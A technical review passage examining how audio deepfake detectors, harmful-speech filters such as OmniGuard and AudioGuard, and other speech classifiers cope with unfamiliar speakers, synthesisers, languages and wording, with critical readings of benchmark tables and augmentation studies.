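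Detectors can also use a speaker's voice as a shortcut to the label. In *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, Dar and Ross (2026) argue that common training corpora link certain speakers to "real" or "fake". They measured how much a detector's output for one recording changes when the speaker context changes. Across two detectors and two datasets, this sensitivity was 29 to 52 times higher for misclassified recordings than for correctly classified ones. An uncertain detector's output may shift easily for any reason, so they also converted the voices in 500 recordings to check that the measure reflects more than low confidence. They recommend the measure for finding speaker-dependent failures.

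### New speakers, a new synthesiser, and both

*TwinShift* uses the four-cell design but varies the synthesiser instead of the sentence. The researchers took 100 speakers from Emilia, a collection of real speech, and treated 50 as familiar and 50 as new. They trained four published detectors on real speech and on fakes from the synthesiser F5-TTS. The test fakes came from F5-TTS or from HierSpeech++, which works on a different principle. Both synthesisers can imitate people they were not trained on. The table gives equal error rates averaged over the four detectors.

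| | Familiar speakers | New speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar synthesiser | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| New synthesiser | 39.6% | 54.8% |

The interaction, now in error rates, is

$$(54.8-1.0)-(5.2-1.0)-(39.6-1.0)=11.0 \text{ points}.$$

New speakers raise detection error by 4.2 points when the synthesiser is familiar and by 15.2 points when it is new. With the familiar synthesiser, the RawBMamba detector had an error of 0.6% for both familiar and new speakers. With the new synthesiser, new speakers raised its error from 47.2% to 56.0%. A developer who tested RawBMamba only with the familiar synthesiser would have concluded that new speakers made no difference.

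As with the impaired-speech results, the interaction depends on the scale. Suppose the scores for real and fake speech are normally distributed with the same spread, and their means are $\delta$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\mathrm{EER} = \Phi(-\delta/2).$$

The four average error rates correspond to separations of about 4.7, 3.3, 0.5 and −0.2. New speakers therefore reduce the separation by 1.4 with the familiar synthesiser but by only 0.8 with the new one. On this scale, the two changes together reduce the separation by less than the sum of their separate effects. The extra 11 points appear because a detector with widely separated scores can lose a lot of separation before it makes many errors, while one that is already close to guessing cannot. A test with a familiar synthesiser can therefore greatly underestimate how many extra errors new speakers cause, but the result doesn't show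 that an unfamiliar synthesiser makes detectors more sensitive to voices.

When both were new, three of the four detectors had error rates between 56% and 59%, so they tended to rank fakes as more genuine than real speech. The fourth, RawNet2, had an error rate of 46.6%. The experiment used only one pair of synthesisers, in one direction, so other pairs could give quite different figures.

### Where the genuine speech came from

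The "new speakers" in this experiment appear only in the fakes. The researchers used the 50 held-out people solely as models for synthetic speech and took all genuine speech from the 50 familiar people.

*TwinShift* uses unfamiliar voices only in the fake recordings, which can distort the speaker effect in either direction. Suppose an unfamiliar voice makes any real or fake recording seem slightly more genuine. If both classes had new voices, their scores would shift together and the equal error rate would not change. In *TwinShift*, only the fakes' scores shift towards those of genuine speech, so the error rate rises. If unfamiliar real voices instead tend to look fake, the experiment would not reveal this problem, because it contains no such voices.

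Detectors can misclassify genuine speech when it is unusual. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (2026) tested seven detectors on recordings in which the emotion changes within an utterance. With the decision threshold fixed, such changes in real speech raised the false-alarm rate by up to 24.4 percentage points on IEMOCAP. For a bank that screens its callers, these false alarms would matter at least as much as missed fakes, since most callers are real people whose voices were not in the detector's training data.

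A fairer experiment would also include real speech from the 50 new people. Researchers could then test new voices in the real speech only, in the fakes only, or in both, and report false alarms and misses separately at a threshold chosen beforehand.

### Six environments

The main *TwinShift* benchmark has six environments, each with its own synthesiser, real speech and speakers. The researchers trained the four detectors in one environment at a time and tested them in all six. The table below shows equal error rates averaged over the detectors, with training environments as rows and test environments as columns.

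| Trained on | MeloTTS | ParlerTTS | ElevenLabs | HierSpeech++ | F5-TTS | OZSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeloTTS | 0.3% | 2.4% | 3.8% | 45.9% | 39.4% | 78.7% |
| ParlerTTS | 5.3% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 49.7% | 37.1% | 66.4% |
| ElevenLabs | 6.9% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 52.3% | 40.1% | 68.7% |
| HierSpeech++ | 26.3% | 19.8% | 21.4% | 1.7% | 50.1% | 55.3% |
| F5-TTS | 44.4% | 46.3% | 26.2% | 59.6% | 2.8% | 54.1% |
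| OZSpeech | 95.9% | 85.4% | 90.1% | 55.1% | 56.6% | 0.8% |

(One detector has exactly the same error, to five decimals, on F5-TTS and OZSpeech after training on ParlerTTS, so one of those entries may be a copying mistake.)

Outside the diagonal, the speakers and the synthesiser are always new, but the errors range from 2.4% to 95.9%. All the errors below 7% are for pairs among MeloTTS, ParlerTTS and ElevenLabs, three environments whose real speech comes from the same two collections but from different people. Every other pair also differs in the source of the real speech, and with it the microphones, rooms and audio processing. Their errors are all at least 19.8%.

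*TwinShift* attributes the failures to synthesiser and speaker, but part of them probably comes from the change in real recordings. The benchmark can't show how much, because the three compatible synthesisers also all use built-in voices, whereas the other three imitate the people in the real speech. The four-cell experiment isolates the synthesiser's effect better, since all its real speech came from Emilia, and a new synthesiser alone still raised the error to 39.6%. A benchmark that varies such conditions more separately, like the one Garg, Cai and colleagues present in *ShiftySpeech*, is better suited to measuring how much each contributes.

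The built-in voices may also give detectors a shortcut. In the MeloTTS environment, all the fakes use one of five voices and all the real speech comes from 24 other people, so a detector could tell them apart just by recognising the voice. That may contribute to the near-zero errors on the diagonal. However, the detectors also did well on ParlerTTS and ElevenLabs, which use other voices, so they must have learned more than the five voices.

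Transfer also depends on direction. Detectors trained on HierSpeech++ had an error of 19.8% on ParlerTTS, but those trained on ParlerTTS had an error of 49.7% on HierSpeech++. The researchers suggest that some synthesisers leave consistent traces that help detectors recognise other fakes, while others leave subtle traces that occur nowhere else. They support this partly with a t-SNE plot, which is weak evidence. The number of training voices doesn't explain the difference. The HierSpeech++ environment has four speakers and the F5-TTS environment has 365, but training on HierSpeech++ gave lower errors than training on F5-TTS on all three environments with built-in voices.

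The strangest result is in the OZSpeech row, where an error of 95.9% on MeloTTS means the detectors separated real from fake almost perfectly but with the labels swapped. Almost no plausible difference in voices could cause this. Background noise could, for example if OZSpeech fakes were noisier than their real counterparts and MeloTTS fakes were cleaner than theirs. No one has checked this explanation, but a reversal this complete almost certainly involves a cue whose relation to the label differs between the two environments.

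The four detectors learned from one synthesiser at a time, and *TwinShift* describes none of them as using a pretrained encoder, so they do not represent the best current systems. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*, report much better results on a public leaderboard after training on many sources. But *What Survives the Codec Shift* (2026) still describes unseen synthesisers and datasets as challenging.

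### Which speech sounds carry the evidence

*TwinShift* does not test new wording separately. Wording alone can change a detector's verdict, as Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*. The earlier formula for a pooled vector suggests one reason. If a real and a fake version of a sentence have the same timing, their pooled vectors differ by

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{fake}}-\mathbf{r}_{\text{real}}=\sum_k \pi_k\,(\mathbf{m}_k^{\text{fake}}-\mathbf{m}_k^{\text{real}}),$$

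where $\pi_k$ is again the share of frames belonging to phone $k$. A new sentence changes these shares. If synthesis distorts an "s" more than an "n", a sentence with few "s" sounds gives the detector less to work with. Three studies from 2026 examine how evidence differs between phones, though none of them compares familiar with new sentences.

In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on frozen WavLM vectors and tested it on ASVspoof 5, a large deepfake corpus. The test set includes fakes from 16 synthesis methods, and none of its 737 speakers appear in the training data. The equal error rate was 8.52% overall but exceeded 20% for two of the methods. To find which parts of a recording influenced the detector, they used Grad-CAM, which weights the activity of a network layer by how strongly it affects the output. They then averaged the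 result over each phone.

The most influential phones differed between synthesis methods and between speakers. The synthesis method accounted for 13.5% of the variation in influence for the vowel in "go", the largest share for any phone. For one of the three speakers shown as examples, the most influential phones included "l", a long "a" and "b", while for another they included the vowel in "go" and the "sh" in "she". Stretches without speech accounted for between 7% and 25% of the total influence, depending on the method.

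Every test speaker was new, so these results show that a detector's evidence varies among new speakers, but they do not show that unfamiliarity causes the variation. The detector's confidence differed significantly between men and women for 15 of the 16 methods. However, Taylor's team gives no effect size for this difference, and with over 540,000 fake recordings even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The team acknowledges that Grad-CAM also cannot establish causes. A highlighted phone may merely coincide with a pitch movement that helps reveal the fake. For content shift, it is reasonable to infer that a sentence without the revealing phones would be harder to judge, but this is untested. Taylor and colleagues propose removing individual phones as a next step, which would test the inference more directly.

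### Phones under emotional conversion

*Phoneme-Level Deepfake Detection Across Emotional Conditions Using Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Nallaguntla, Kshirsagar and Avila, 2026) compares real emotional speech with neutral speech that two systems converted to the same emotion. The study used two speakers, four emotions and the same sentences throughout, so wording cannot explain any differences between the real and fake speech.

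For each phone, they averaged the WavLM frame vectors within each occurrence and used a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the real and fake distributions were. They also trained a separate classifier for each of 38 phones to tell real from fake. Divergences were 34 to 64 for the vowel in "book" and 6 to 10 for "n". The classifiers' accuracies were much closer, at 74% to 92% for the vowel and 74% to 83% for "n".

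The researchers conclude that phones with a larger divergence are easier to detect. They calculated 16 correlations between divergence and accuracy, one each for vowels and consonants under every combination of emotion and conversion system. All 16 were positive, ranging from 0.16 to 0.75, but only seven were statistically significant. Four would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 16 times. The relation is probably real in some conditions, but it is too inconsistent to predict how detectable a particular phone will be.

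Some of the divergence may also come from having too few examples. Divergence is highest for sounds that are rare in English, such as the vowel in "book" and the consonants in "church" and "judge", and lowest for very common ones such as "n" and "t". Estimating how a vector with hundreds of components varies takes many examples, and with only a few, two groups can look different by chance. The test sets were also small. For the vowel in "boy", every accuracy is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests the classifier was tested on only 16 occurrences.

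The study does not describe splitting its data by speaker or sentence, so sounds from the same recording could appear in both the training and test sets. Its results concern which sounds the conversion systems alter for two familiar speakers. They make it plausible that detection depends on the mix of sounds in a sentence, but the experiment held that mix constant.

### Detection in a new language

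A new language changes all the words and may add phones absent from training. In *Segmented vs. Contextual Phoneme Encoding for Cross-Language Audio Deepfake Detection*, Nallaguntla, Fursule and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on German, English and Spanish and tested them on French, Italian, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian. To make the languages comparable, they sorted all sounds into eight categories, such as nasals, simple vowels and silence.

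The table compares two ways of producing a vector for each phone, using equal error rates on the five new languages with WavLM-Large and one fixed set of weights for the categories. The first method cuts the phone out of the recording and gives only that segment to the encoder. The second gives the encoder the whole recording and then selects the frames that belong to the phone, so each vector can include information from neighbouring sounds.

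| Input to the detector | All categories | Silence removed at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Phones encoded alone | 12.3% | 35.7% |
| Phones encoded in context | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| Whole recording, no phone categories | 1.6% | – |

Phones encoded alone carried little usable evidence in new languages. When the team trained a detector on a single category of isolated sounds, the error was 37% to 44% for every category except silence, where it was 16.4%, so the first system in the table relied mainly on pauses. Pauses do not depend on particular words, so they can help in any language, but they may also reflect how each corpus was recorded and trimmed. The contextual system relied much less on silence, although its silence vectors could contain traces of the surrounding speech.

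A detector that averaged the whole recording had a lower error than one that divided it into phonetic categories, with all six encoders tested. The categories help show where the evidence lies, but they don't make the detector more robust.

The 1.6% shows that a detector can work well when the language is new. This fits the source-tracing benchmark, where models trained on five languages performed almost as well on a sixth. But the study does not report test errors for the three training languages, so it is unclear how much the new languages raised the error. It also does not state whether the synthesisers behind the test fakes, or the speakers they imitated, appeared in the training data. A new synthesiser made a large difference in *TwinShift*, so familiar synthesisers could explain much of the low error here.

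The selection of recordings may have made the test even easier. The team excluded every recording in which the alignment software had marked a stretch as unidentified speech, more than a third of the usable recordings. Such marks often indicate words missing from the pronunciation dictionary. These words are rare, and according to Sun and colleagues, synthesisers tend to behave irregularly on rare words.

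A direct test of content shift would train a detector on some scripts and test it on others, keeping speakers and synthesisers fixed. *AUDETER* (2025) is a suitable starting point because it pairs every real recording with matched fakes from 21 synthesisers. The detector then cannot use wording to predict the label, so any drop in performance on held-out scripts must come from how sounds and words affect the traces of synthesis.

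### OmniGuard and speech from one synthesiser

For a harmful-speech filter, by contrast, the correct label depends mostly on the words, so an unfamiliar voice matters mainly where it changes how well the system recognises those words.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built such a filter from the internal vectors of LLaMA-Omni, a language model that accepts speech. They first looked for a layer that represents a spoken sentence and its transcript in similar ways. If $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the vector for recording $i$ and $\mathbf{t}_i$ the vector for its transcript, they scored each layer by

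$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{t}_i)-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{t}_j).$$

The score is high when recordings resemble their own transcripts more than the transcripts of other recordings. It peaked at layer 21 of 32. Because transcripts don't record the speaker's voice, a layer chosen this way should give more weight to the wording than to the speaker, although the team did not test that.

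They then trained a small classifier on the vectors from this layer. The training speech was harmful and harmless English prompts read by a synthesiser called Kokoro. Because Kokoro read both kinds of prompt, the classifier could not use Kokoro's sound to tell them apart. The greater risk is that the classifier works only for speech that LLaMA-Omni processes as accurately as Kokoro's.

Accuracy averaged 93% over nine test sets, but Kokoro also generated the speech in at least five of them. Those five test new wording from a familiar synthesiser, like the "familiar synthesiser" row in *TwinShift*. One of the other benchmarks has almost equal results for M and F, presumably male and female voices, at 94.4% and 93.8%. This is the only comparison between voices. The paper gives no results by accent or for familiar versus new speakers.

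Several of the test sets, including AdvBench, contain only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100% on them. OmniGuard scored 98.9% on AdvBench but 82.0% on a set of internet comments that includes harmless ones. The lower figure is a better guide to how the filter would treat ordinary users.

### AudioGuard and separate checks for sound and words

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) divides the task between two components. One examines the sound for things a transcript would miss, such as gunfire, a child's voice or a public figure's voice. The other transcribes the speech with Whisper and classifies the text. Rules then combine the two results. For example, a rule might block a recording only if the scores for a public figure's voice and for misinformation both exceed their thresholds.

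With this arrangement, the speaker's voice can affect the text check only through transcription errors. Error rates can still differ between groups of speakers, as they did between native and non-native speakers in Fluent Speech Commands. To prepare the text classifier for transcription errors, Kang and colleagues converted training text to synthetic speech and transcribed it with a recogniser, which raised the classifier's accuracy on their speech test from 90.2% to 93.6%. Synthetic speech probably triggers few of the errors that recognisers make on real accents.

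The benchmark covers more than 50 speaker identities, 17 languages, cloned voices of public figures, children's voices and background noise. Mixing noise into the speech test lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 79.3%. The paper gives no separate results for different accents within a language, or for familiar and new speakers. Much of the speech is synthetic, including the versions in other languages, which are machine translations run through a speech synthesiser.

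The results by language measure the effect of a large change in wording. A version of the text classifier trained only on English had an F1 score of 0.86 in English and between 0.56 and 0.69 in the other 16 languages. Kang and colleagues call this strong transfer because training improved the score in every language, but filtering would still be much less reliable for a Hindi speaker (0.56) than for an English speaker.

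The combined scores may be unreliable. Kang and colleagues count a combined answer as correct only if the system classifies both the sound and the words correctly, so combined accuracy can't exceed sound accuracy. But on one test with voices from the company ElevenLabs, combined accuracy is 89.0% and sound accuracy is 79.0%. On the main speech test, the two are equal to three decimals for AudioGuard and all five systems it was compared with. That could happen only if every system classified the words correctly whenever it classified the sound correctly, which is unlikely. The combined column may just repeat the sound results.

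On the main speech test, AudioGuard's combined score was 83.2%, against 35.7% for Google's Gemini 3. On the words alone, the two were practically equal, at 93.6% and 93.4%. AudioGuard's large lead therefore comes from recognising children and public figures by voice, which it was specially trained to do. The lead is not evidence that AudioGuard handles harmful wording from unfamiliar speakers any better than Gemini 3.

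A test of whether a harmful-speech filter works equally well across accents would need people with several accents to read the same harmful and harmless sentences, with both the speakers and the sentences absent from training. The share of harmful sentences missed and the share of harmless ones blocked for each accent would show whether the filter fails to protect some speakers or blocks them too often.

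## Varied training data, augmentation and speaker-invariant training

A developer whose classifier does badly on new speakers or sentences can alter existing recordings, collect more varied ones, or train the classifier to ignore differences between speakers' voices. Altering recordings requires the fewest resources. The developer adds the altered copies to the training set only after splitting the data, for the reasons given earlier. The copies keep their original labels, and the hope is that some of them resemble speech the classifier will later process.

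### What each augmentation changes

| Alteration | What changes | Shift it could cover | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | The background | New rooms and microphones | Voice, delivery and words |
| Faster or slower playback | Duration, pitch and resonances together | New voices and speaking rates | Words and relative timing |
| Time-stretching | Duration | New speaking rates | Voice, pitch and words |
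| Pitch shifting | Pitch | Higher and lower voices | Words, timing and the shape of pitch movements |
| Vocal-tract warping | Resonances | Longer and shorter vocal tracts | Words and timing |
| Voice conversion | Timbre and average pitch | New voices | Words and most of the delivery |
| Synthetic speech | Words, and often the voice | New sentences, and some new voices | The synthesiser's own habits recur in every copy |

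Resonances are the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify. They distinguish vowels, and a shorter vocal tract raises all of them. Vocal-tract warping imitates a change in tract length by stretching or compressing the frequency axis. Playing a recording 10% faster raises both resonances and pitch and shortens the recording, so a 200 Hz voice rises to 220 Hz and three seconds of speech become 2.7.

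Adding noise to a corpus with 16 training sentences still leaves 16 sentences, however many noisy copies are made. Where the sentence reveals the label, as in JTES, the copies preserve that link. Of the alterations in the table, only synthetic speech can supply new wording, and someone still has to write sentences whose labels are known.

Pitch shifting does not reproduce another person's habits of expression. A shift of $n$ semitones multiplies every frequency by the same factor:

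$$f' = 2^{n/12} f .$$

Pitch shifting cannot turn a speaker whose pitch rises with anger into one whose pitch falls. Suppose someone speaks at about 180 Hz when neutral and 220 Hz when angry. Shifting both recordings up three semitones gives 214 and 262 Hz, so anger still raises the pitch by the same ratio of 1.22. In the earlier example with one score, a pitch-shifted copy may resemble the speaker who adds a constant to every score, but never the one who expresses anger weakly.

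An altered copy of a recording is useful only if its label is still correct. A phone recogniser should output the same phones at any pitch, so shifting the pitch is safe. In emotion recognition, raised pitch can be a sign of arousal, so a model trained on many pitch-shifted copies may learn to ignore a useful cue. The problem is worse in deepfake detection, where converting a real recording to another voice makes it synthetic, so the label "real" is no longer correct.

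### Phone recognition on new speakers

Riaz, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition*, tested five augmentations on a corpus of 24 non-native speakers of English with six first languages. They trained on 18 speakers and tested on the other six, one for each first language. The augmentations were added noise, pitch shifting, time stretching, vocal tract warping, and disturbance of the phase, which is the alignment in time of the sound's component frequencies. They call these "acoustic proxies" for unusual speech and do not present them as simulations of a disorder or an accent.

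The team tested a plain fine-tuned WavLM and models with extra outputs for how each sound is made, such as its voicing or the height of the tongue. The table gives phone error rates, which are calculated like word error rates, but over individual speech sounds.

| Model | No augmentation | All augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned WavLM | 14.71% | 14.72% |
| With separate extra outputs | 14.82% | 14.55% |
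| With extra outputs that feed the phone decision | 14.23% | 13.89% |
| The same with an attention layer | 13.60% | 13.52% |

The plain model gained nothing, and the largest gain was 0.34 points. Riaz and colleagues also removed one augmentation at a time from their best system, which additionally learned from unlabelled speech. The error was 13.49% with all five, 13.76% without noise and 13.94% without pitch shifting, with the other three in between. They conclude that every augmentation helps and that pitch shifting helps most.

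These differences are hard to reconcile with the table. The model with the attention layer, trained without augmentation or the unlabelled speech, had an error of 13.60%, which is lower than that of every system from which the team removed a single augmentation. Either some augmentations work only in combination, or differences of a few tenths of a point are mostly chance. Chance seems more likely, given the six test speakers and the lack of reported confidence intervals.

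Training on real recordings of non-native speakers helped far more than augmentation. A WavLM recogniser trained on standard pronunciation had an error of 28.02% on the six test speakers, about twice that of the model fine-tuned on the other 18. Part of the improvement probably comes from learning how this corpus's annotators transcribe sounds, but the rest is much larger than any gain from augmentation.

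### Augmentation for deepfake detectors

ShiftySpeech, the deepfake benchmark mentioned earlier, contains over 3,000 hours of synthetic speech in English, Mandarin and Japanese. It covers seven kinds of source recordings, six text-to-speech systems and twelve vocoders. A vocoder, the last stage of a synthesiser, turns a description of the sound into a waveform. Many of the fakes are real recordings passed through a vocoder, so a fake can have the same voice, words and delivery as its original. A detector trained on both versions cannot use the speaker or the sentence to tell them apart.

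ShiftySpeech trained a detector on the output of one vocoder, HiFi-GAN, with and without augmentation. One augmentation added filtering distortion and short bursts of noise, and another added steady background noise. The table gives equal error rates averaged over all twelve vocoders.

| Test speech | No augmentation | Filtering and bursts | Steady noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese (JSUT) | 1.22% | 1.36% | 0.78% |
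| Mandarin (AISHELL-1) | 10.67% | 9.64% | 15.74% |
| Audiobooks | 9.08% | 9.50% | 8.44% |
| Podcasts | 8.35% | 12.00% | 8.97% |
| YouTube | 17.17% | 18.15% | 18.70% |
| Celebrity interviews (VoxCeleb) | 8.40% | 9.26% | 10.09% |

(The results for individual vocoders on YouTube with filtering and bursts average 20.1%, not 18.15%, so the summary figure may be a mistake. The error rises either way.)

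Steady noise helped on Japanese speech and audiobooks but hurt on the other four. Filtering and bursts helped only on Mandarin. The podcast and YouTube results surprised the researchers, because those recordings contain the compression and microphone effects that the augmentations imitate.

Some of the smaller differences may mean little. The team trained the version with filtering and bursts for 45 passes through the data and the version with steady noise for 15, and apparently trained each version once. In a separate experiment described below, five detectors, each trained on a different set of ten speakers, had error rates on Mandarin from 11.9% to 17.2%. The spread came from the different speakers as well as chance, but it still makes a one-point change from a single training run hard to interpret. The increases of 3.7 points on podcasts and 5.1 on Mandarin are stronger evidence that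 augmentation can hurt performance.

In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) got better results from similar distortions. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter XLS-R encoder on an older deepfake corpus, ASVspoof 2019. They tried white noise and RawBoost, a set of distortions designed for telephone speech, which includes all the types in the ShiftySpeech experiment. They also tried adding 100,000 files based on recordings of about 550 people. Most of the files had been passed through one of 28 vocoders. The table gives the average equal error rate across 14 test sets and the individual rates for two of them. In-The-Wild consists of internet clips of public figures.

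| Addition to the training data | Average | In-The-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.50% | 5.78% | 10.90% |
| White noise | 4.25% | 6.57% | 10.65% |
| RawBoost | 3.88% | 4.29% | 11.87% |
| White noise and vocoded speech | 5.16% | 4.44% | 18.35% |
| RawBoost and vocoded speech | 4.12% | 2.12% | 19.26% |

RawBoost lowered the average error by about a seventh. Adding the vocoded speech to RawBoost halved the error on In-The-Wild but raised it by over seven points on ASVspoof 5. Lopez and colleagues traced the increase to the real recordings in ASVspoof 5. The detector still caught nearly all the fakes, but it also labelled heavily compressed real recordings as fake.

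Matching the training source helped more. A detector trained on the training part of ASVspoof 5, without augmentation, had an error of 7.68% on the test part. Augmenting with white noise, RawBoost and simulated room echo together cut this to 3.57%. Adding audio compressed with Encodec had almost no effect (7.58%), even though Encodec had been the hardest kind of compression for the detectors.

The team then trained a detector on all its data combined, which it expected to give the best results. This detector had an error of 13.33% on ASVspoof 5, against 3.57% for the detector trained on that corpus alone. The version with the lowest average error, 2.61%, left ASVspoof 5 out of its training set and was guided during training by a teacher, a second detector trained only on ASVspoof 5. Its error was 4.34% on ASVspoof 5 and 3.19% on In-The-Wild. The team chose this version by comparing results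 on the test sets, so its average is somewhat optimistic.

Differences in the test data may explain why distortions helped one detector and often hurt the other. The encoder is a less obvious explanation, since both groups used encoders from the wav2vec 2.0 family. Many of Lopez and colleagues' test sets contain telephone or compressed audio, which RawBoost imitates, while ShiftySpeech varies the language and the kind of programme. Neither study tested familiar and new speakers separately. Lopez and colleagues ran their detector on real speech annotated by age, gender, ethnicity, location and first language, and found no sign of bias. But a test with only real speech cannot show whether the detector misses more fakes of some groups than of others.

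### From one training speaker to ten

The ShiftySpeech team also varied the number of training speakers from one to ten while keeping the total number of recordings fixed. They took the speakers from LibriTTS, a corpus of English audiobooks, and made the fakes with HiFi-GAN. They repeated the experiment five times with different speakers, adding one speaker at a time. The table gives the average equal error rates on HiFi-GAN fakes.

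| Test speech | 1 speaker | 2 speakers | 4 speakers | 8 speakers | 10 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 3.52% | 1.79% | 1.34% | 0.86% | 1.36% |
| Mandarin | 26.87% | 28.99% | 15.12% | 15.83% | 15.13% |
| Audiobooks | 23.33% | 14.17% | 10.08% | 8.96% | 9.09% |
| Podcasts | 23.38% | 16.80% | 12.53% | 10.42% | 12.24% |
| YouTube | 30.22% | 24.94% | 22.48% | 21.81% | 22.78% |
| Celebrity interviews | 19.33% | 14.81% | 8.63% | 8.05% | 9.17% |

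The drop in error on Japanese speech, from 3.52% to 1.34%, comes largely from one repetition with an unlucky choice of speaker. In that repetition, the error was 11.56% with a single training speaker and 2.22% with four. In the other four repetitions, a detector trained on one speaker already had an error below 2%. The benefit of more speakers is much clearer on audiobooks and celebrity interviews, where the error fell between one and four speakers in all five repetitions. The Mandarin figures may be unreliable, because four of the five repetitions have identical results for two different vocoders, which suggests that someone copied numbers between tables.

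The team concludes that four speakers may be enough. When the number of speakers rose from four to eight, the average error still fell on five of the six kinds of speech, by 3% to 36% of its value. But the five repetitions gave inconsistent results. On audiobooks, for example, the error fell in three and rose in two. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a small further gain from none.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the voice, because audiobook readers record themselves in different rooms with different microphones, so each additional person also adds a recording condition. The team argues that any gain must come from the new speaker, because each training set contains the previous one's speakers. But training can also go wrong by chance. In one repetition, adding a third person raised the error on YouTube from 28% to 43%, and adding a fourth lowered it to 21%. Adding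 the third person also sharply raised the error on most of the other test sets, which looks more like one failed training run than the effect of a voice.

Another result suggests that resemblance to the training voice matters little for these detectors. One detector, trained on HiFi-GAN fakes of a single woman, had a lower average error on British and American men (7.0% and 7.7%) than on British and American women (9.8% and 8.7%). If unfamiliar voices were the main difficulty, the error should have been higher for men, whose voices are generally less like the training voice.

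Four speakers may be enough here only because the encoder had already learned from speech in 128 languages. Saeb and colleagues' activity classifiers, which had no pretrained encoder, kept improving on new people as the number of people in the training data rose to 30. Emotion classifiers may also need more speakers, because people express the same feeling differently and those differences cannot be learned directly from unlabelled speech. Vocoder traces probably vary less from person to person than emotional expression does.

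### One vocoder or many

ShiftySpeech gives evidence both for and against training on varied fakes. Using Japanese speech, it trained detectors on vocoders released up to a certain year and tested them on later ones.

| Error on vocoders from | Trained on vocoders from 2018 | From 2018–2019 | From 2018–2020 | From 2018–2021 | On HiFi-GAN only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 18.42% | 12.38% | 10.69% | 8.41% | 5.42% |
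| 2023 | 7.21% | 2.83% | 1.74% | 1.35% | 1.20% |
| 2024 | 5.20% | 1.46% | 1.12% | 1.08% | 0.72% |

Adding each further year's vocoders to the training data lowered the error, but training on HiFi-GAN alone gave a lower error than training on all of them together. The researchers suspect that detectors learn to rely on crude traces that older vocoders leave and newer ones lack. From this and the speaker results, they conclude that detectors work better in unknown conditions when trained on less varied data, from one vocoder and as few as four speakers, without augmentation.

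But the choice of vocoder matters a great deal. In the test on British and American speakers, detectors trained on HiFi-GAN had errors between 9% and 16% for every age group, accent and gender. Detectors trained only on WaveGlow had errors between 40% and 50%, little better than guessing. The team knew HiFi-GAN was a good choice because they had compared it with other vocoders on the test domains. A developer without such a comparison might pick WaveGlow. When the team trained on several vocoders, the average error stayed between 13.6% and 14.8% whichever one they left out. Training on several vocoders therefore protects against a bad choice, though the error is somewhat higher than with the best single vocoder.

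The conclusion also rests on at most ten speakers and one family of detectors, all with the same kind of pretrained encoder. Training on Lopez and colleagues' 28 vocoders improved detection on In-The-Wild but worsened it on ASVspoof 5, which doesn't support a general rule that either more or less variety is better. The current abstract of the ShiftySpeech paper no longer recommends less varied data. It reports that every shift tested significantly worsened detection, and advises evaluating detectors against the shifts one expects.

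A developer who can obtain a few examples from the new conditions can also adapt the classifier to them. Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting to New Voice Spoofing*, use a prototypical network, which summarises a few labelled examples of each class and compares new recordings with these summaries. With as few as 10 examples, it reduced the equal error rate by up to 32% in relative terms on some datasets. A reduction of that size would lower a 10% error rate to 6.8%. Someone must first recognise the new kind of fake and collect examples of it.

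### More speech, but less emotion

Adding speech to the training data can even make a model worse at a speech task. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) studied a model that turns sounds and text into vectors in a shared space and classifies a recording by picking the label whose vector is closest. After Tonmoy added a large set of recordings of single words and read sentences to the training data, accuracy rose from 13.3% to 89.4% on spoken keywords but fell from 34.8% to 21.1% on RAVDESS emotions.

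The training objective explains why this can happen. The model learns to match each recording to its own caption and not to others. In simplified form, the loss for a recording with vector $\mathbf{a}_i$ and caption vector $\mathbf{t}_i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathbf{a}_i^{\top}\mathbf{t}_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{a}_i^{\top}\mathbf{t}_j/\tau)} ,$$

where the sum includes the competing captions and $\tau$ controls how much the closest competitors count. If one caption is "yes" and the others are different words, the model can find the right caption from the word alone. It gains nothing by representing the tone of voice.

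Tonmoy tested two datasets for restoring emotion accuracy. The first was CREMA-D, which has 7,442 recordings of actors speaking twelve fixed sentences in six emotions. Many of its captions share a sentence and differ only in emotion, so the model has to use tone to tell them apart. After a short fine-tuning run, emotion accuracy rose to 50.8%, and keyword accuracy fell only to 84.5%. The second dataset had 29,428 recordings with captions that named an emotion or a sound such as laughter. The same number of passes through this larger set left emotion accuracy unchanged. Most of its captions also described a scene, such as a man yelling near some ducks, so the model could identify the caption from the other sounds without using the emotion.

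To check this explanation, Tonmoy kept the 29,428 recordings but replaced their 25,392 distinct captions with 16 that described only the emotional tone. Emotion accuracy averaged 31.0% over three training runs, compared with 22.1% with the original captions. Grouping recordings with similar scenes, so that the competing captions were more alike but still distinct, had no such effect.

Replacing the captions also turned the task into something close to ordinary emotion classification, as Tonmoy acknowledges, so the improvement is not very surprising. The test also favours the method, because RAVDESS and CREMA-D both consist of acted emotions on fixed sentences. On IEMOCAP, accuracy rose only from 20.4% to 22.3%. Apart from the caption experiments, each result comes from a single training run.

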